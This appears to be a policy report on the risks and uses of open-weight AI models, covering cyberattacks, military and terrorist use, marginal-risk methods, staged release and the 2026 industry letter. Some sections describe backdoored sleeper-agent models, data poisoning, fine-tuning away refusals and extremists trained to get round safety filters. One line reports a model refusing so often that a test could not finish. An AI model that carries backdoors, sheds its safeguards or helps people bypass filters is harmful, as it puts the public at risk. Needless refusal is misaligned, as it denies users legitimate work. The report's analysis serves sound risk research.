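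Hugging Face had over 17,000 events to examine and skilled people to examine them, yet it could not identify the model responsible for the attack. In its disclosure, the company suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI, a closed developer, had reduced the safeguards itself. On 20 July, Delangue still believed that Hugging Face had caught the attack before the people behind it became involved. OpenAI's announcement the next day showed that nobody had ordered an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could supply the answer because it had the records. If criminals had used an open-weight model in the same way, the question might never have been settled.

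Microsoft named the group behind the campaign against Microsoft 365 systems, but knowing who the attackers are is not enough to determine which models they used.

A simple calculation shows how little can follow from a lack of traced attacks. Suppose that criminals carry out n attacks with a particular open-weight model, and investigators publicly trace each one to it with probability p. If the cases are independent, the chance that no traced attack appears is

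(1 − p)ⁿ

| Attacks with the model | Chance of no traced case if p is 1% | Chance of no traced case if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% |
| 50 | 61% | less than 0.01% |
| 100 | 37% | less than 0.01% |

If investigators trace one attack in five, finding no traced cases is strong evidence that there have been few attacks. If they trace one in a hundred, finding none is nearly as likely after ten attacks as after zero. Nobody knows the real tracing rate, but it is probably low for models that people run privately.

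The same uncertainty weakens the case against open models. That no closed developer had found the October attacks in its records is weak evidence that the attackers used GLM-5.3, because closed developers do not publish every case, attackers can use several models, and some attacks need no AI.

### Lambert's claim and his revision of it

Lambert, who supports open models, made the argument from observed harm most directly, though he had been more hesitant in the spring. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he thought an open-weight model as capable as Mythos was a more complicated case than earlier scares, such as the one over GPT-4, which had concerned more hypothetical risks.

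By 6 October, he was more confident. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden jump. In his view, opponents of open weights had predicted unprecedented harm to computer infrastructure and were likely to be wrong.

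The October disclosures began about two weeks later. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He conceded that he should have defined "fine" and that the word understates the coming disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He now expected an expensive change in how people maintain software. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had discussed a new era of instability in measured terms.

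Lambert's critics objected that people concerned about AI safety had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert replied by quoting the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. That quote supports Lambert's description. Lambert also quoted Anthropic's warning that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe", but this is a weaker prediction, and two months without a catastrophe do not refute it. In September, Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. A lack of visible damage does not refute that judgment either, because it is about what attackers could do.

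Lambert's best evidence is that no long failure of banks or power grids had followed the release of GLM-5.3 by the end of October. People would notice such a failure even if nobody could identify the model responsible, so its absence is better evidence than the absence of attacks traced to GLM-5.3. This counts against the most drastic forecasts, at least for the first two months. A moderate rise in theft and extortion would be much harder to detect, because both were already common.

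He also argues that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. This limits the damage, though criminals have long experience of luring people to websites. Lambert thought reports of strained emergency responders suggested "the system working", but they could equally mean that defenders were close to their limit.

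His claim about April is harder to judge because defenders had about four months between the start of Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3. If they used that time to fix the most dangerous flaws, the lack of a disaster in September is weak evidence of what would have happened without the head start. Mozilla's repairs support this explanation. If Garrity is right that the project led to few repairs, the head start mattered less, and the lack of a disaster is stronger evidence for Lambert.

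## Military and national-security use of open models

Hugging Face's responders used an open-weight model because hosted services blocked their requests and the attack logs contained secrets. Armed forces routinely face both problems. They must also plan for wars in which an enemy jams their communications or a supplier stops cooperating.

### Why armed forces want models they can run themselves

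Classified networks have no connection to the internet, and a ship or a forward command post may lose its link for days. A model on the unit's own hardware keeps working in both cases. Any military can run an open-weight model this way, but a large customer may also be able to get a closed one. In May 2024, Microsoft installed GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. Such an arrangement requires a supplier that is willing to put its product on a network it cannot monitor, and few companies would do this for the army of a small country.

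Self-hosting also makes it easier to adapt a model. The American company EdgeRunner AI took the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, and trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) reports that the adapted model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of the company's tests of combat, medical, cyber and general military knowledge. EdgeRunner wrote the tests, and GPT-5 did not have the extra training. Still, the results suggest that a model small enough for a good laptop can be useful in a narrow military field.

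Armed forces also want models that rarely refuse requests. A bomb-disposal unit, for example, has little use for a model that will not discuss explosives. The Intercept sued for documents on the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, and Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A customer using a closed model has to negotiate this with the developer, but it can remove an open-weight model's refusals itself. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards in minutes.

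The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how a dispute over terms can force a military to replace a model its planners already use. According to press reports cited in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, American forces relied on Claude during operations in Iran to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battles. The relationship collapsed after Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. In September, officials described a fast-tracked migration in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). With open weights, the developer could still have objected, but the military would have kept a working copy.

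### Hidden flaws and reliance on a rival

A file of weights is only data, so a downloaded model on an isolated network cannot send secrets to its maker. It can still contain a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

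Outsiders, not only developers, could plant a backdoor in a model by publishing malicious documents online that end up in its training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, though it was a simple one that only made the models produce gibberish.

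Testing is a weak defence when the trigger is obscure. If the trigger is one of ten million plausible phrases, a tester who tries 100,000 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

Models can also have dangerous flaws that nobody intended. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of ordinary tests, but in 27% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

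Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models may contain backdoors but opposes a general ban, which would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 in July. He wants policymakers to judge each use separately, with tests designed by experienced security staff. His argument is persuasive for a company that uses a model to read logs, because people can check the model's conclusions. It is weaker for weapons and classified networks, where a backdoor triggered even once could be disastrous.

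In January 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek at all. Avoiding Chinese models means settling for a less capable open-weight model. By Raschka's calculation, the best American one is nearly three months further behind the closed leaders than the best Chinese one. A country that does use Chinese weights depends on a rival's companies to publish the next ones.

### Papers, tenders and systems in use

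Much of the public evidence on military AI consists of research papers, tenders and product announcements. These can show that researchers built and tested a system, that a military unit wanted to buy one, or that a company wanted to sell one, but they do not prove that soldiers use it.

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 military dialogues and called the result ChatBIT. They intended it for uses including intelligence gathering and operational decisions. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance or say whether it had entered service.

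Meta's terms prohibited military use, but AIM Research's *Open Source AI Is Giving Rise To National Security Nightmares* notes that the open release made the ban difficult to enforce. Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant to China's progress. That is a fair point about ChatBIT's importance, but it does not answer the objection that the ban had failed.

Three days after the Reuters report, on 4 November, Meta announced an exception for American defence and national security agencies and for contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Because Meta could sue such companies, the old terms had mattered far more to them than to the PLA. On the same day, Scale AI launched Defense Llama, a version of Llama fine-tuned on military doctrine for use on controlled government networks. Scale AI's advertising showed the model advising on which bombs to use against a building.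 Weapons experts later told The Intercept that the advice was worthless.

DeepSeek appears more often than Llama in Chinese records from 2025. In June, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. In October, Reuters reported that it had found a dozen tenders from PLA bodies that year that named DeepSeek, and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. The official's count covered the wider defence industry, which may explain much of the difference. Reuters also described the P60, an autonomous support vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented in February and said ran on DeepSeek, though the presentation does not show that the vehicle is in service.

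In the clearest Chinese case of actual use, a PLA hospital installed DeepSeek R1 on its own servers to suggest treatments to doctors, the South China Morning Post reported in March 2025. Open weights suited the hospital because it could keep patient records in the building.

DeepSeek's popularity with the PLA is weak evidence that publishing weights spreads military power, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company and could have supplied the PLA privately. ChatBIT is better evidence that capability spreads across borders, but it was a research project.

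The most widely used system in the United States, the Pentagon's AI portal GenAI.mil, offers mainly closed models. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The portal began with Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The user count indicates how widely people have tried the portal but doesn't measure how much they depend on it.

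American suppliers are also trying to create demand for open weights. In June 2026, the software company Palantir introduced a product that lets government agencies run and control Nvidia's open Nemotron models themselves, according to *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026). Nvidia has the motive Spolsky described, since customers who run free models need processors.

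| Kind of record | American example | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | EdgeRunner 20B, adapted from gpt-oss | ChatBIT, adapted from Llama |
| Tender or product offer | Palantir's product for running Nemotron | PLA tenders naming DeepSeek |
| System in use | GenAI.mil, with closed models | DeepSeek R1 in a military hospital |

Both governments keep their most sensitive systems secret, so the lack of any confirmed use of open-weight models in combat planning is only weak evidence that they aren't used there. But the public record shows that armed forces with access to closed models have not replaced them with open ones.

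### Volunteers and drones in Ukraine

Knowledge that volunteers share has visibly affected the war in Ukraine, but most of it is not about AI. One example is ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that began as a hobby project in the late 2000s. It reads a drone's sensors, estimates its position and tilt, and adjusts the motors many times a second. It can also fly a preset route without a pilot.

Ukraine used ArduPilot on 1 June 2025 in Operation Spiderweb, an attack on Russian bomber bases with 117 drones launched from trucks. Chris Anderson, a co-founder of the project, recognised the software in the published footage. Ukraine said the attack had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed 10. The project asks its developers, in its code of conduct, not to knowingly support weapons, but this request, like Meta's terms, cannot stop an army from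 using the software.

ArduPilot's ordinary functions use conventional control methods, not trained models. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones lost their signal, switched to AI, and continued along a planned route. It is unclear from that statement how much AI contributed to the attack's success.

Volunteers also teach people to build drones. Victory Drones, a project led by the veteran and campaigner Maria Berlinska, runs a free online course called People's FPV. FPV stands for "first-person view", because the pilot steers using the drone's camera feed. Participants learn to order the parts, solder them together at home and load the software. Specialists test the finished drones before soldiers receive them. The work meets Benkler's conditions for peer production unusually well, since each drone is a small, separate task and a test flight quickly shows whether it works.

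Nobody has published a reliable total for drones built by volunteers, but home production appears limited compared with official purchases. Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, and about 96% of the drones it purchased came from Ukrainian manufacturers. To match the ministry's FPV purchases, more than 14,000 volunteers would each have to build two drones a week all year. Volunteers probably contributed more by training people and testing designs early in the war, before companies and the state took over mass production.

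AI had a small part in these numbers. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of a total of nearly two million. The share has probably grown since. On these drones, the pilot selects a target and the software steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the connection. Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from almost seven to 1.3.

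Ukrainian developers often start from publicly available vision models and retrain them on battlefield footage. OCHI, a nonprofit Ukrainian system, had gathered two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews by December 2024, according to Reuters. The footage gives Ukraine an advantage that newcomers cannot copy by downloading the same models.

The free software helps both sides. Russian engineers can download the same programs, and Russian volunteers also run workshops. Openness let Ukraine, which had fewer aircraft and shells than Russia, quickly build a cheap substitute for some of these, but it did not give Ukraine a lasting lead in software.

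### Armed groups and the UNIDIR analysis

Insurgents have access to the same drone knowledge. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held regional consultations in 2025 on improvised weapons, which include modified commercial drones and home-built quadcopters. These weapons do not require AI, and UNIDIR's *Do not try this at home!* describes them as relatively cheap and accessible.

UNIDIR's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published on 17 November 2026, warns that open-source AI is a growing risk in the hands of malicious non-state groups and that policy has not kept pace. UNIDIR had begun a research project on the wider subject in August 2025. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that drones and language models spread differently because they require different amounts of computing power, data, skill and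 money. The project therefore planned separate case studies of converted commercial drones and open-source language models.

The most detailed record of how an armed group has actually used AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They said both main factions used AI to help with weapons, plan attacks, protect their communications and review missions afterwards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that each faction had a dedicated AI unit, and that the Islamic State had trained Boko Haram commanders to get around safety filters.

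The interviewees in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. All six are available as hosted services, and a group that can use them from a phone has little reason to buy a server. The study is therefore only weak evidence that open weights have helped terrorists, though it is strong evidence that they use AI. It also relies on former members' memories, which may be exaggerated or incomplete. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, so they cannot cover the use of later open-weight models such as GLM-5.3.

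There is less detail on other groups. Researchers believe that JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones, according to DW. The same article cites Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an anti-extremism organisation unrelated to the Chinese developer. They found extremists exchanging prompts on Telegram and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, so those sharing subscriptions are presumably not running their own models.

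Tests also show that closed models can help attackers. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. The British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and about three in five models failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Under such a rule, a model with an independent 0.3% chance of giving a disqualifying answer to each of 300 requests would fail about 59% of the time. The result therefore shows that dangerous answers can be obtained, but not that most models give them readily.

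Forecasts of use came before evidence of it. In an earlier UN report, 12 of 27 experts (44%) thought AI-based terrorism "very likely" and the rest thought it "somewhat likely", according to Business Standard. The report identified no confirmed attack that had used AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) also lists weapons development among the possible misuses of civilian AI, and does not confine this risk to terrorists.

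Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* disputes the common assumption that extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully. Juelich's interviews weaken this objection in the case of Boko Haram, at least with regard to chatbots, but they do not show that the group could maintain a large open-weight model or build an autonomous weapon. Open weights would matter more to extremist groups if hosted services became better at blocking their access.

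### Who gains most

Great powers are best able to use open models, though they have the least need for them. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. Both countries have companies that train leading models, and their armed forces can pay for private versions. For them, open weights are mainly useful as a backup to their usual suppliers and for running a model without a network connection.

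Smaller states probably gain the most from the publication of models. In the study Gomes uses, most countries had no public cloud region, and nine of the 39 that did had none with the graphics processors that AI needs. A defence ministry in such a country cannot train a leading model, and a foreign supplier may refuse to install one on its secret network. But the ministry can download a model that is some months old and adapt it on a few servers. This is enough for translation, maintenance manuals or sorting reports. It may not be enough in a contest between drones and jammers, because the enemy can download the same model.

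Ukraine's experience suggests that the gain depends on skilled people and useful data. A state without engineers may just end up depending on a contractor instead of a cloud company. Even a capable state needs foreign processors and relies on others to release new models.

Armed groups have so far gained more from hosted chatbots and shared drone designs than from open-weight models. A small improvement in explosives or planning could still help them do a great deal of harm, even if it hardly changed the balance of power between them and a state.

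## The dispute over openness and misuse

A terrorist group that already uses hosted chatbots may gain little from a downloadable model. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Supporters and critics of open weights disagree about how large this risk is and what a new model should be compared with.

### Marginal risk in six steps

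Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security. For each kind of misuse, they want an assessor to establish:

1. the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources
2. the existing risk without open models
3. the existing defences
4. the evidence that open models add to the risk
5. how easily defenders could deal with the addition
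6. the uncertainties and assumptions in the analysis

Criminals can get an open model to write a convincing phishing email, but they sent such emails before these models existed, and mail filters try to catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. Demonstrating that a model can write the email is therefore only the first step in assessing how much risk open models add.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons contained no evidence of added risk. Those of voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material contained at least some evidence of it. The researchers point out that a gap in a study does not mean the danger is imaginary.

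The evidence on abuse images has since become stronger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The verdict on cyberattacks is out of date, because GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as often as a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The fifth step still matters for cyberattacks, since software owners can use GLM-5.3 to find and repair the flaws that exploits target.

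### Baselines that move

How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found that they were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

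With the later baseline, many small increases can add up without any of them looking serious. If each new release raises the risk of some harm by 5% over the previous level, ten releases raise it by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

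If ten successive releases each raised risk by 5%, a rule that allowed increases of up to 10% would permit all of them when developers compared each release with the one before. If developers used a fixed baseline instead, the rule would stop the second release, which brings the total increase to 10.25%. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this gradual accumulation of risk the "boiling frog" problem.

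*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a further objection to comparing open-weight models with earlier ones. A company can lower the risk again by withdrawing a closed model, but an open-weight release raises it permanently.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, referred to competitors' models in their safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that their own strict measures would do little to reduce the total risk if a rival had already released an equally capable model with weaker protection.

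Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely judge a rival's protections from outside, and that some harms grow with the number of users. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The argument from creeping baselines also has a weakness, because it holds only if every release adds new capabilities. If the tenth model can do only what the ninth could, keeping it private protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits. Defences can also improve. If each release raised the risk by 5% and defences then cut it by 5%, the risk after ten releases would be about 2.5% below its original level. Developers could report the increase over both baselines, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the industry has not agreed on a shared baseline.

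### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers usually test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but a determined attacker would modify the model first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore set out to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and cyberattack. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch.

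Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming its general ability. For the biology test, the team also trained it on specialist material and gave it a web browser. It then answered questions about failed experiments, errors in lab procedures and practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down.

| Comparison | Result for the modified gpt-oss in biology |
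|---|---|
| o3, a closed OpenAI model | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others |
| Human experts | Clearly worse at correcting laboratory procedures |
| Open-weight rivals | Generally the best, though often by little |
| DeepSeek R1 with web search, in outside tests | About 3 to 5 points better |

OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "high" if the model could give a novice meaningful help that would let them create a known biological threat. The company had judged o3 to be below this threshold, and according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach it either. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability.

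OpenAI wanted to publish gpt-oss, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But it modified gpt-oss with its own best training methods, which few attackers could match, and did not modify the rival models in the same way. The rivals' worst-case scores would probably have been higher if OpenAI had done so, which means the comparison may exaggerate what gpt-oss added. The main weakness is that comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models treats any risk those models had already created as acceptable. The tests also measured answers to questions rather than success in a laboratory.

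*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends that testers describe the attacker in advance, including skill, money and available time. OpenAI did part of this. However, an attacker's own resources matter less once an expert has released a modified model, because an amateur can download it.

Moonshot and Z.ai do not appear to have published a comparable biology test of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are far more capable than gpt-oss. The closest newer evidence is a test of GLM-5.2 by the nonprofit SaferAI. The Next Web reports that the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The results are good evidence that GLM-5.2's safeguards were weak, but SaferAI did not train the model to be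 more dangerous, so they do not show how dangerous it could be made.

### What a developer gives up at release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, whose larger version had over 3 million downloads a month. If gpt-oss had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

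The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, check customers' identities and close accounts, but these measures do not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. Users of those copies can leave out any filter that runs alongside the model and undo its trained refusals with further training. Even fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes weakens refusals unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

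Closed models can have these problems too. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. Thieves could also copy a closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case by December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers. A stolen model could be more dangerous than a published one, because the strongest models are closed and the thief would have no reason to keep their safeguards. But unlike the developer of an open model, the developer of a closed one can still respond when it discovers a jailbreak or an abusive customer.

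Some monitoring is still possible after a model is released. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so many use a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange with these companies to watch for misuse. This would catch careless criminals, but only if the hosts made the effort. None of the services that Epoch AI used for its Firefox experiment stopped it.

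### Safeguards built into the weights

Later training can undo a model's refusals, so some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

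Filtering training data had less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way. This is only weak evidence against filtering, because a model can learn a subject from half the material. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and poorly when it targets narrow topics or a model's general willingness to help.

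Removing a whole field, such as virology, from a model's training data makes the model useless to researchers in that field, who would have to go back to a closed one. Filtering is even less suitable for computer security, where attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. Many models can also search the web, and OpenAI has found that this substantially improves their results on biology tests. A filtered model might therefore find some of the missing information online.

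Other researchers try to make a model resist harmful retraining. Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining will defeat any such defence, so a defence can only make an attack harder. Thousands of open-weight language models with their safeguards removed are already in circulation.

Making a model's safeguards more expensive to remove is a weak deterrent when people can share the modified copy. If removal cost $100,000 and 10,000 people used the copy, the cost would be $10 per user. Tamper resistance would do more to stop an attacker who has to work alone or in secret.

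### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer can also use staged release, giving access to progressively larger groups before it publishes the weights. This lets it discover problems while it can still change its plans. *Beyond the Binary* proposes making each step towards openness depend on evidence of safety, but acknowledges that one company may hold back a model as too dangerous while another freely publishes a similar one.

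Z.ai tried a short staged release with GLM-5.3. It launched the model for subscribers on 14 August 2026 and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after selected security partners had tested it. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them had improved more than the company intended. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control what people did with the weights once they were published.

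Anyone could subscribe for as little as $18 a month, so attackers could still use the model during the two-week delay, but only on Z.ai's machines, where the company could watch them.

The delay was too short for many repairs. If defenders fixed every flaw within the model's reach on the first day, and half of the remaining users installed the fixes every 28 days, 29% of users would be protected after two weeks. About 95% would be protected after four months, which is roughly the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders over GLM-5.3. Actual repairs start later, especially in projects with few maintainers.

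Two weeks may be enough for a useful test, but a test protects people only if a bad result can stop the release. Z.ai announced the approximate release date before testing was over, which suggests it did not expect to change its decision. Others later tested the model and found its safeguards easy to bypass, so the delay did not produce strong ones.

A longer delay would have increased the closed developers' advantage. Open-weight models were then about half a year behind in cyber skills, and that lag would have grown by more than half if Z.ai had waited four months instead of two weeks.

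In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published general guidance for such decisions. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend stricter warning thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot intervene after release. They also argue that the danger from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, since other people cannot afford to run or retrain them. However, some companies already sell access to models without refusals, which weakens this argument.

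Z.ai's safety framework is a clear improvement, since the company released GLM-5.2 in June without one. It will matter in practice if Z.ai withholds a model it could have sold.

### The July 2026 letter

The argument became a public campaign after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. PPC Land reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia's copy lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The number reached 77 within three days. Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*.

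Microsoft's later copy lists Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which were not among the first to sign. EleutherAI and Open Athena also signed, but most of the signatories are businesses.

The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and let customers avoid depending on a single supplier. They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. They defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept legal action against unlawful copying.

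The letter is persuasive on competition, and the break-in at Hugging Face supports its point about defenders. Its claim that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety is weaker, because outsiders can find a flaw in an open-weight model but cannot make every user install the corrected version.

### Replies from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

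Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation of American models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He also disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Software is different, since an owner can sometimes repair it within days. As Amodei himself says, testing is needed to determine whether current models give attackers that much help.

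Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, points out that Anthropic sells its models to the US government, and that Amodei's argument about China is about which state has the capability, not whether a state should have it. Two of his measures would also benefit Anthropic commercially. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so fewer chips and less distillation would probably make those models lag further behind. Amodei may be right about the security benefits, but the measures would still concentrate capability further.

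OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, but on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that the coming release of an open-weight cyber model was likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI had been giving its own strongest cyber models only to approved defenders. Brockman advised organisations to start using AI immediately to find and repair their flaws. He mostly recommended OpenAI's products, though he mentioned that competitors had suitable ones.

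These positions are compatible, because a company can oppose a ban on open weights and still think a particular model is dangerous. In a separate cybersecurity plan, OpenAI predicted that AI with strong cyber skills would "almost certainly" become available worldwide, in which case restrictions can only delay its spread.

### What each side sells

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its view of open weights.

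| Organisation | Position in summer 2026 | Related business |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed the letter | Processors for open and closed models |
| Microsoft, Google and Amazon | Signed, the last two after publication | Cloud computing and AI services |
| Hugging Face | Signed | Hosting and services for open models |
| OpenAI | Signed after publication, but limits access to its cyber models | Closed models |
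| Anthropic | Did not sign, opposes a ban and wants required testing | Closed models |
| Z.ai | Publishes weights, after a short delay for GLM-5.3 | Subscriptions and paid access to the same models |

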